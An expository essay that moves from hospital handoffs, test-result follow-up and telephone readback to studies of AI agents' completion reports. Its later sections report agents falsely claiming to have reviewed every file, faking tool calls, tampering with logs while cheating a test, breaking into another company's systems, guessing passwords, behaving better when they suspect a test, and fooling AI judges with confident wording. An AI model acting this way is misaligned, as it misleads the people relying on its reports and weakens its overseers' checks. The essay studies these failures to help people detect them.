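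A tracking list also works only if patients stay on it until someone has dealt with them. In October 2026, HSIB's successor, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), warned that a function in England's electronic referral service could remove patients from hospitals' worklists without notice. HSSIB's *News, events and blog* describes the referrals as "silently dropping off". Staff who saw a shorter list could easily assume that colleagues had dealt with the missing patients.

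### Releasing results directly to patients

Patients can avoid many of these problems if the laboratory's report reaches them without passing through a doctor. In the United States, a rule that took effect in April 2021 prohibits healthcare organisations from interfering with patients' access to their electronic health information. *Don’t Worry, We’ll Call You* (2026) reports that patient portals now release results as soon as they are final, routinely before the doctor who ordered the test has seen them.

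A patient may therefore learn of a possible cancer alone, from a report written for specialists. The article argues that this causes anxiety separate from that caused by the bad news itself, because the patient may not understand the report or know when a doctor will call. It proposes that doctors talk briefly with the patient when they order the test, and offers a five-step guide for this conversation. The article does not measure how many patients suffer such anxiety or how many the conversation would help.

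Direct release would have given Rhodes a chance to notice the error if his copy had included the laboratory's advice to see a specialist within two weeks. But direct release doesn't ensure that anyone acts, because some patients never open the portal, and others may take a doctor's silence to mean that the doctor has read the report and isn't worried.

HSIB recommended a compromise in 2019, in which the health service would notify patients digitally of unexpected significant findings on scans after an agreed time. The delay would give a doctor the chance to explain the finding first. If the doctor never called, the patient would still be told, provided the notice went out automatically. But the system would have to identify which findings were significant. If it relied on a flag from the laboratory or the radiologist, a patient with a result like Rhodes's would still get no message, so sending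 every result once the time had passed would be safer.

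## Hospital handoffs in which the receiver repeats the message

Doctors changing shifts can question each other before one of them goes home, while a patient waiting for a test result often has nobody to question. The doctors' conversations are called handoffs or handovers. *Standardisation Strategies for Nursing Handovers in Paediatric Hospitalisation* (2026), a review of how nurses hand over children's care, cites an estimate of more than 4,000 handovers a day in a typical university hospital.

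In a handoff, the outgoing doctor passes on information about the patient, a list of unfinished tasks and responsibility for the patient's care. Any one of these can be lost even when the others get through. For example, an incoming doctor may know that a patient needs a blood test tonight but assume that someone else will take the sample.

### What a nod shows

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe how two people establish that one has understood the other, a process they call grounding. A listener may not notice that the speaker said anything, may notice but not catch the words, may hear the words correctly but not understand what the speaker meant, or may understand. The speaker can't tell which until the listener provides some evidence.

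Clark and Brennan argue that speakers ordinarily look for positive evidence that the listener has understood, such as a nod, a fitting reply or continued attention. If speakers looked only for signs of trouble, such as a puzzled question, and otherwise assumed understanding, they would be applying the silence-means-success rule to conversation. Clark and Brennan argue that they would then often accept things they had little reason to believe.

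In this account, a nod is positive evidence, but it shows only that the listener *believes* they have understood, which is also true of a doctor who has misunderstood a dose. A fitting reply is better evidence because the speaker can compare it with what they meant. It also moves the conversation forward, so people can avoid the endless confirmations of the two generals, although they settle for less than certainty.

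The evidence people need that they were understood depends on what they are trying to do. Clark and Brennan's standard is understanding "sufficient for current purposes", and they note that mistakes are more serious in some exchanges than in others. A doctor passing on a dose should therefore want stronger evidence than a friend passing on gossip.

Incoming doctors often say very little during handoffs. For *Medical handovers* (2025), Harms, Stukker and colleagues filmed 12 simulated intensive-care handoffs at a Dutch teaching hospital. The incoming doctors gave 206 replies consisting only of words such as "yes" or "okay". They asked no questions while their colleagues described the patient's history and admission, even during pauses. Most of their questions and comments came in the last two parts of the handoff, when the doctors discussed tasks and remaining queries. In eight of the 12 handoffs,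 they also spoke up during the account of the patient's current condition, mostly to ask for clarification or confirmation.

In one recording, the outgoing doctor described a heart tracing and the incoming doctor said "okay". Moments later the incoming doctor interrupted to ask for the findings again, probably after falling behind while taking notes. Harms and colleagues conclude that both doctors treat the early part of a handoff as the outgoing doctor's turn to speak. If so, an "okay" during that part may be little more than politeness.

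Suppose incoming doctors misunderstand one task in ten, and they nod 95% of the time when they have understood and 90% of the time when they haven't. A nod then lowers the chance of a misunderstanding only from 10% to 9.5%. Now suppose the outgoing doctor asks for a summary, which incoming doctors get right 95% of the time when they have understood but only 20% of the time when they haven't. A correct summary lowers the chance of a misunderstanding from 10% to about 2%.

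### The five parts of I-PASS

I-PASS, a handoff method named after the initials of its five parts, ends with such a summary. The table shows how Dr Osei, who is leaving at 8 p.m., might use it to hand over an invented patient, Mrs Hall, to Dr Lind.

| Part | What the doctor says |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Mrs Hall could get worse tonight. |
| Patient summary | She is 71 and came in yesterday with pneumonia. The antibiotics are working, but her potassium was high this afternoon and she has had treatment for it. |
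| Action list | She needs a repeat potassium test at ten. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If the result is above 6.0, get a heart tracing and call the kidney team. |
| Synthesis by receiver | Lind says that Mrs Hall's pneumonia is improving, that she will look up the ten o'clock potassium result, and that she will get a tracing and call the kidney team if it is above 6.0. |

Osei notices the words "look up". Nobody has arranged for the blood sample, and he meant Lind to take it herself. He tells her, and she adds it to her list. If she had only nodded, she would have looked for a result after ten, found none and perhaps assumed that the laboratory was slow.

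An exact readback might not have exposed the mistake. Lind could have said "repeat potassium test at ten" while believing that a nurse would draw the blood. She revealed the misunderstanding by describing her plan in her own words. Exact repetition is better for the threshold of 6.0, because a paraphrase such as "if it's very high" loses the number.

Because a summary is shorter than the original message, Osei can't tell whether Lind forgot a missing task or left it out to be brief. He needs to compare her summary with his action list and ask about anything missing. He may also overlook an error in the summary, as air traffic controllers did with about a third of wrong readbacks.

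### What happened when hospitals adopted I-PASS

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied I-PASS among residents (doctors in specialist training) on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They compared a six-month period before each hospital introduced the method with the same calendar months afterwards, covering 10,740 admissions. Nurses searched records and incident reports for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each case without knowing which period it came from.

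| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harms per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable harms per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Spoken handoff time per patient | 2.4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harms by 30%, or about one harm fewer for every 70 admissions. Handoffs took no significant extra time.

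A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes at the hospitals. The number of unpreventable harms, which hardly changed, provides a partial check. If the nurses, who knew which period they were in, had searched less thoroughly the second time, they should have found fewer of these harms too.

Errors in taking patients' histories and examining them fell from 43 to zero, which seems more than better handoffs could achieve. Without that category, the overall error rate still fell by about 21%. Medication errors, the largest group, did not fall significantly.

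*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) later tested whether the method would work outside children's wards and with less support from researchers. The study followed 32 hospitals, including 12 community hospitals. The share of handoffs in which the receiver gave a very good or excellent summary rose from 31% to 83%. Residents reported 47% fewer harms from poor handoffs.

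The 47% figure is weaker evidence than the 2014 figures. It comes from surveys of residents who knew that their hospital had adopted I-PASS, and only 58.6% of the surveys came back. A resident who had just spent months practising better handoffs might well be less inclined to blame a handoff for a patient's injury. Several of the researchers also hold equity in a company that trains hospitals in handoffs, although they designed the study before the company existed and a separate team analysed the data.

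The most direct challenge comes from a trial by Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues (2021) in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. All the units began with their usual handoffs and switched to a Spanish version of I-PASS at different times. Researchers could compare units that had switched with units that had not, which helps separate the effect of I-PASS from other changes over time.

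Doctors in the Argentine units included far more of the required items in their handoffs, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days both before and after the switch. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, so a 20% reduction is possible, but the 30% reduction from the 2014 study is just outside it. The two studies covered different kinds of ward and measured harm differently, so both results may be correct.

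Other studies also find it easier to improve handoffs than to show a benefit to patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that eight of nine targeted elements were still better after 18 months, but rates of readmission, urinary infection and blood clots had not changed significantly. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (2026) reports improvement in every part of the handoff at a Sudanese hospital.

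Handoffs may also cause fewer deaths than their reputation suggests. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* (2026) examined 21,136 emergency visits in Québec City that led to a hospital stay. About half involved a handoff between emergency doctors. After adjustment, patients who were handed off had an 11% higher risk of dying in hospital, but the confidence interval ran from 6% lower to 30% higher. Even if the true increase were 30% and handoffs caused all of it, they would account for only about 13% of the deaths. Better handoffs could still prevent many nonfatal injuries.

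### How much credit the summary deserves

None of these studies tested the receiver's summary by itself. In the 2014 study, residents also attended a two-hour workshop, practised in role-plays, used new written forms and received feedback from senior doctors who watched them. Any of these could have reduced errors. The forms alone might have reminded Osei to write "take blood at ten".

Receivers repeated information significantly more often at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At two of the other three, the error rate rose slightly. This suggests that more repetition does not guarantee fewer errors, though the numbers at a single hospital were small enough for chance to hide a benefit.

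Hospitals have also reported gains from methods that put less emphasis on the receiver, such as SBAR, which organises what the sender says into situation, background, assessment and recommendation. *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients* (2026) reports that handoff errors fell from 18.0% to 6.8% after a children's hospital service introduced an electronic version. The study has the same weakness as other before-and-after studies, but it suggests that much of the benefit could come from giving the sender a clear format.

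*Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises* (Boyd, Cumin and colleagues, 2014) provides more direct evidence for repetition. Team members passed on information more successfully when the receiver read it back. Simulations can't show whether real patients benefit. To test that, researchers would need to assign some wards to full I-PASS and others to I-PASS without the final summary, then count the harms in each.

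Doctors also have to keep using the method. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (2025) describes the benefits for residents as clear but leaves open whether more experienced doctors would keep I-PASS going.

### Reading back laboratory results by telephone

When a laboratory finds a dangerously abnormal result, someone usually telephones the ward. A single wrong digit can matter, so exact repetition suits the task better than a summary. People repeat numbers they need without being trained to do so. Clark and Brennan cite recordings of calls to British directory enquiries in which customers repeated the telephone number more than 70% of the time.

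The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a goal set by the organisation that accredits US hospitals. Under this goal, a person who receives a result or order by telephone writes it down, reads it back and then gets confirmation from the caller. The receiver writes first so that the readback also checks the note, which other staff will use later. The caller must confirm the readback aloud, whereas an air traffic controller can stay silent if the readback is correct.

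Chemical pathologists at Tygerberg Hospital in South Africa tested the practice by monitoring all the critical results they telephoned in one month. They asked each recipient to repeat the patient's name, folder number and results. In 472 calls they detected 51 errors, a rate of 10.8%. About two-thirds were in the folder number and only 6% in the patient's name. The error rate overstates the danger to patients, because a wrong folder number may do no harm if the name is right. But a wrong number could also lead staff to enter the result in the wrong record.

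Readback adds little work by comparison. If each one took 15 seconds, the 472 calls would have needed about two extra hours over the month, or a little over two minutes for each error found. Many laboratories seem to have accepted the extra time. CAP Today's *Study findings in brief* reports that, in a survey of 121 institutions, 96% of calls about critical results included a readback.

But a readback can correct errors only if someone makes the call. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory also examined reports from staff who had discovered critical results by calling the laboratory or checking the patient's record. In most of these cases, the laboratory had never reported the result. Like the pilots' incident reports, these reports can't show how often the failure happens. A ward expecting a result needs a set time after which it will call the laboratory if the result hasn't arrived.

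### After a correct summary

Suppose Lind corrects her summary and intends to take Mrs Hall's blood at ten. At 9:50 another patient's heart stops. Lind spends an hour with him and forgets the sample. Her summary was good evidence that she understood the task, but it could not show that she would do it, just as the opened alerts in Houston did not show that a clinician had acted.

The owner waiting for news of 40 invoices would at least check the inbox in the morning. Osei knows that Mrs Hall needs the test, but he has gone home and is no longer waiting for the result. He has left Lind responsible both for the task and for noticing if nobody does it.

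As an end-to-end check, the ward's software could keep the test on a list until a new potassium result appeared in Mrs Hall's record, and alert a nurse at 10:45 if there was none. Some tasks, such as explaining a treatment to a relative, may leave no result for software to find. For those, the doctor who takes over from Lind in the morning could start with the previous night's action list and ask what happened to each item.

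## AI agents' completion reports compared with their records

Someone who gives a task to an AI agent can often check what the agent did in an agent log. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs each tool the model calls, passes back the result and can save everything in this log. The model also writes a final report, but usually no software checks that the report matches the log.

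*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. A user asked Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, to go through 80 files one by one, flag problems and fix what it could. The agent reported that it had finished all 80 and supplied a full write-up, but it had opened only 11 of them.

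### What a record can prove

The log records an agent's actions, such as which files it opened, while the state of the system afterwards shows what the agent achieved, such as whether a refund is in the database.

Neither record is good evidence if the agent can alter it. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on a test. Some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their logs and tried out ways to tamper with them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 96 of about 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A harness should therefore save its log where the agent can't alter it.

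### False success in customer service

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages with the state of a database. The runs came from tau2-bench, a public test in which an agent deals with a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state a correct agent would have left it in. Agents built on eight models failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs.

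Advani then searched the closing message of each failed run for set phrases. Advani counted words such as "successfully" or "has been" as a claim of completion and classed those runs as false successes. Phrases such as "I cannot", or a transfer to a human, made a run an honest failure, meaning the agent reported the task as unfinished. Advani classed messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, as ambiguous.

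| Service | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

A customer sees the closing message but not the database. If every successful run ended with a claim of completion, about 11% of such claims were false in the airline runs, 12% in retail and 0.4% in telecom.

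A person who read 200 of the failed runs agreed with the phrase rules on 91.5% of them, but the rules are still rough. Each run passes or fails as a whole, so an agent that changed a flight correctly but refunded the wrong amount could truthfully write "your flight has been changed" and still be counted as a false success. The rules also count "Shall I proceed?" as an honest failure, even though the agent hasn't admitted that anything went wrong.

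The share of failures that agents presented as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that this reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

A correct database doesn't prove that the agent worked properly either. Cao and colleagues, whose study Advani cites, examined runs that an earlier version of the test had counted as successes and found that 27 to 78% broke procedural rules, for example by skipping a required check.

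### Why telecom agents made fewer false claims

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently. If an agent said that a phone was working again when it wasn't, the customer could object, and the agent would have to keep trying or admit that it had failed. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the records. An independent check may well discourage false success, but Advani's data can't establish that it does.

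Telecom was the only service where the customer had this power, and it produced just 15 false successes, but other differences may also partly explain the low count. Agents failed in 11% of telecom runs, compared with 22% in the other two services. Many of Advani's search phrases concern refunds, reservations and orders, which probably come up less often when a customer has a faulty phone. Telecom agents may also have transferred more difficult cases to humans, which the phrase rules count as honest. Running the same telecom tasks with a customer who can't check anything would give a fairer comparison.

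### A status field that always contained "success"

Advani's second set of data comes from AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, such as those for email, payments and shopping. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder. Newer models have long since overtaken all four, so the failure rates are mainly of historical interest, but the data are still relevant to how a report should be designed.

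An AppWorld agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, and a program separately tests whether the apps contain the right data. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail". An owner reading their status field could tell that the agent had reached the end, but not whether it had done the task.

The other two designs wrote "fail" 454 times and were right every time. They also wrote "success" 2,014 times, but 1,425 of these entries (71%) were false. Of all their runs with a status, 76% had failed, so a run marked "success" was only about five percentage points less likely to have failed than their average run with a status.

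An owner can spot a field like this without checking any of the tasks. If an agent has finished 1,000 tasks of ordinary difficulty and has never written "fail", the field probably isn't registering failures, just as FirstEnergy's alarms weren't.

### Why AI judges missed false successes

Reading logs takes time, so developers often use a second model, called a judge, to read them and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges on the customer-service runs: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

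Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score, 0.64, after Advani deleted the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 with the message left in.

Confident language misled the judges. Advani also had them compare false successes with honest failures. Both groups had failed, so a judge unaffected by the wording should have scored about 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, meaning they usually rated the false successes as more successful. In a smaller test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite honest closing messages as confident ones, leaving the rest of the logs unchanged. Two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

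The judges did little better when the closing message was removed, so its wording can't be the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.63 even when it also received the list of actions a correct agent would have taken, so the judges didn't simply lack information. The model apparently failed to compare that list carefully with the log.

Advani reports equally poor results for judges on AppWorld, but these are weak evidence of the judges' ability. The judges saw only the sequence of calls to the apps, and they again had to tell false successes from honest failures. The task was incomplete in both cases, so even a perfect judge of completion would have scored 0.5.

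A simple program that learned which words and phrases accompany false success did better than any judge on the customer-service runs, scoring about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. But it had learned the vocabulary of particular services. Versions trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored below 0.7.

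Advani states that the best judge caught only 13% of false successes when it flagged 10% of runs. Comparing this figure with the program's is unfair to the judge, because false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the program's test and nearly half of those in the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have caught only about 21% of the false successes in its test by flagging 10% of runs. The AUROC scores don't depend on the share of false successes, so the program's lead is real but smaller than the catch rates suggest. Newer judges may also do better. For tasks where a mistake would be serious, Advani recommends checking the state of the system directly.

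### Reviews that skipped files

OverclaimBench, a test by Smyth and colleagues, gives its judge an easier task. A program first works out from the log which files the agent opened. The judge (Claude Opus 4.8) receives that list and the agent's report, and only has to decide whether the report describes the coverage truthfully.

The test has five tasks, each asking for a one-page brief based on 100 to 519 files. In one, the agent reviews the security of a billing service, and in another, it decides whether a collection of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off. All the files for a task fit within the amount of text each model can process at once, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room.

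Smyth and colleagues used a very lenient definition of reading a file. They counted a file as "touched" if a tool returned to the model at least one line that appears in no other file. An agent that searched all the files for the word "password" would touch every file from which the search returned such a line, even if it read nothing else there.

Twelve models each ran 20 times on every task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code. This produced 1,140 reviews. The table gives the results for six models and the total for all 12.

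| Model | Reviews | Every file touched | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | Full coverage falsely claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| All 12 models | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

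Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of reviews. They falsely claimed full coverage in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in only about one in five. Even if agents claimed full coverage in all 366 complete reviews, more than half of their claims of full coverage (409 of 775) would be false.

Every prompt told the agent to report how it had scoped its review, so the agents' silence about coverage can't be explained by a failure to ask. An agent that had skipped half the files could have fully met the request by saying so in one sentence. The reports that owners received were usually untrue.

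Even among the reviews in this test that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and spread the evidence across files because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the 67.9% figure should not be read as a rate for ordinary work. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models. Still, the tasks were feasible, and the prompts did not pressure the agents to hide anything.

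### Defects that nobody looked for again

Each task had one to four planted defects, such as a payment service that stored full card numbers or a backup job that reported success while failing. Smyth and colleagues counted how many of these defects the agents' reports left out.

| Coverage and report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Every file touched | 32% |
| Gap not mentioned | 42% |
| Full coverage falsely claimed | 58% |
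| Gap admitted | 77% |

The misses came mainly from unread text, and the false claims did not cause them. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 2% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the rest. A reader who believes that an agent has checked every file has no reason to look again. Across the complete reviews and those that falsely claimed to be complete, agents missed 46% of the defects.

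Some agents missed a defect in material they had read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified the proof. The model may have reproduced a familiar version of the argument instead of describing the one it was given.

### When agents delegate to other agents

Many agents can pass part of a task to subagents, which are other agents that do the work and report back. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six models to use subagents in 600 reviews and forbade subagents in another 600.

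| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Incomplete reviews that falsely claimed full coverage or hid the gap | 81% | 94% |
| All reviews that did so | 276 of 600 | 183 of 600 |
| Planted defects reported | 50% | 70% |

Subagents made the reviews more thorough, and readers were misled less often overall. But when a review was incomplete, the agent was even less likely to disclose it, possibly because the main agent, like the owner of the 40 invoices, relied on other agents' reports. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on its subagents' claims without verifying them. The remaining gaps may also have been smaller and easier to overlook.

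### What developers have measured

Developers publish their own measurements in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports on tasks that the company's models attempted during training. A classifier flagged attempts in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.59% of attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison, and 0.18% of those by Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it probably missed others.

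OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tempt models to be dishonest. Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming to have run checks that it had not. Sol was also ten times as likely to fail to mention that its search tool was broken. These ratios show improvement from Sol to Astra, but not how often either model misleads people in normal use.

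For a more realistic estimate, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents. A monitor flagged minor misbehaviour, which includes overclaiming success, in 13.6% of Astra's runs and 19.5% of Sol's. The real difference may be smaller, because the monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there.

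Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. For this reason, Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, considered the low rates it found weak evidence. Transformer quotes a similar doubt from Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. He was not encouraged that particular kinds of misbehaviour had dropped from a high rate to almost none between the two models.

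The figures for Google's models come from outside researchers. Gemini 3.1 Pro left some files untouched in all 40 of its reviews for Smyth and colleagues, and it admitted this in six. In Advani's study, two Gemini 3 models claimed success in 40 to 50% of their failures. METR's report on the most advanced models of early 2026 also found that they overclaim, and that they cheated more on its hardest tasks.

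Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their changes.

These rates run from under 1% to more than 50%, largely because the researchers divided by different things.

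| Measurement | Share of | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews | 53% |
| Smyth and colleagues | All reviews | 36% |
| Advani, customer service | Failed runs | 36% |
| Advani, customer service | All runs | 6% |
| Transluce | Real coding sessions | about 2% (severe cases) |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Training attempts | 0.18% (clear-cut cases) |

To decide whether to believe a particular "done", an owner needs the rate of false completion reports across all runs on similar work. If the owner already suspects that the task was too hard for the agent, the rates for failed or incomplete runs are more relevant, and they are far higher.

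### Why agents do less than they report

When agents skip files and then hide it, the skipping and the hiding may have different causes. Pressure to save money could explain the skipping. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that the people who graded models' answers preferred long ones, so models learned to write them. Developers then rewarded brevity to cut costs and sometimes went too far, so models quietly did less than users had asked.

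In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become "lazy". Anthropic attributed the problem partly to an attempt to make the model more concise. But brevity can't explain a false claim to have read every file, since "I read 11 of the 80 files" is about as short as "I read all 80 files".

The leading explanation for the false claims is that training rewards apparent success. During training, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose that apparent full success earns 1 point, an honest report of partial work earns r points, and a false claim earns nothing if the grader catches it, which happens with probability q. A false claim then earns 1 − q points on average, so it pays better than honesty whenever

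1 − q > r

If an honest partial report earns 0.3 points, the grader has to catch more than 70% of false claims to make honesty the better choice. A grader that reads only the final report will catch very few.

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which, according to Smyth and colleagues, blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite two studies on human graders. In one, an assertive tone made answers seem more factual than they were. In the other, training on human ratings made models more convincing but did not improve their correctness as much. Advani's judges also favoured confident failures over honest ones, so models like them would probably make poor graders too.

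Anthropic has documented a similar process with password guessing. Some of its training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. The model then guessed passwords in other tasks. When Anthropic audited its computer-use tasks, it found that about half either rewarded some form of cheating or made it possible. This shows that faulty rewards can get into training and affect behaviour elsewhere, though guessing passwords differs from misreporting work.

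Smyth and colleagues also consider a subtler possibility, goal misgeneralisation. If the training tasks were so easy that models always did what they reported, a model that had learned to finish the work would have earned the same rewards as one that had learned to report it as finished. They would behave differently only later, on long and tedious tasks. Anthropic's figures are some evidence against the pure form of this idea, because its classifier found false reports during training. But these were rare, and Anthropic does not say how many earned a reward.

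Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed full coverage about as often as those that had read almost all of it. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that agents lose track of what they have read. If they did, most of the false claims should come from agents that had read nearly everything, since a few missing files are easy to overlook. More capable models within the same family were also no more honest about incomplete reviews, although one might expect them to keep better track.

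Attempts to change the training have had mixed results. After the problems with o3, OpenAI began rewarding models for reporting failure on impossible tasks, yet its later GPT-5.6 models claimed full coverage or hid the gap in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour partly to changes in how it grades models during training, but it also changed other parts of the training. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model, one with a grader that reads only the final report and the other with a grader that also checks the log, and compare how often each misreports its work.

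## AI agents whose tools and tests raise no error

An agent's final report can agree with its log and still be wrong. Suppose the invoice agent queries a database for the 40 customers it must bill, and the database returns only 20 of them with a normal status. The agent sends 20 invoices and reports that it has billed everyone, and nothing in the log shows that 20 customers are missing.

In an experiment reported in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), an agent had to total the revenue in a table, but the tool returned only half the rows. The agent reported a total "across all rows" of $32,000, when the right answer was $48,750. It had correctly summed the rows it received.

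### An experiment with nine kinds of fault

Kaynar and colleagues built a test bed that could make a chosen tool call fail. Agents had eight tools for working with real files, databases, a small local web server and a command shell. Each of the 30 tasks had a known answer and a second way to find it, so an agent could still succeed if its first source failed.

The test bed introduced one of nine faults when the agent first made a particular call. Some faults, such as a locked database, cleared on half of all retries, while others, such as denied permission or missing rows, never cleared. Four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) attempted every suitable combination of task and fault three times, for a total of 2,100 runs.

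Another model compared each final answer with the known correct answer and classed it as fabricated if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value. The 32,000 total therefore counts as a fabrication, although the agent invented nothing. Honest failures include runs in which the agent gave no result.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
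| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command failed | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| All faults | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Agents that were denied permission rarely found the answer, but most of them admitted it. Agents given partial data fabricated answers in 124 of 324 runs (38.3%), two and a half times as often as those denied permission. That rate may understate the danger, because the fault changed what the agent received in only 223 of the 324 runs. In some of the other runs, the tool had only one row to return. If all 124 fabricated answers came from the 223 affected runs, the rate there was 56%.

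Fabrication rates also varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 5.5% of all its runs, compared with 19 to 26% for the other three models, but it still fabricated answers in 27.2% of its partial-data runs.

### Accepting faulty data at first contact

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that agents mostly accept faulty data at first contact, which they call "silent ingestion". With partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. When a fault was permanent, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if agents fabricated answers because they had retried many times and were running out of steps.

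The retry counts are weak evidence for that conclusion. When a tool returns a partial table, no error prompts the agent to retry, so these runs automatically fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. Retrying would also have returned the same bad data, so an agent that suspected a problem had good reason to look elsewhere.

A second experiment gives better evidence because Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the tool returned, keeping the tasks and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it reported that the data was unavailable.

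The share of honest failures was almost the same in all three cases, at 23 to 25%. Agents answered correctly 42.0% of the time with partial data and 60.5% with the explicit denial. So the denial mainly helped agents find the right answer, presumably because they knew they had to try the second route.

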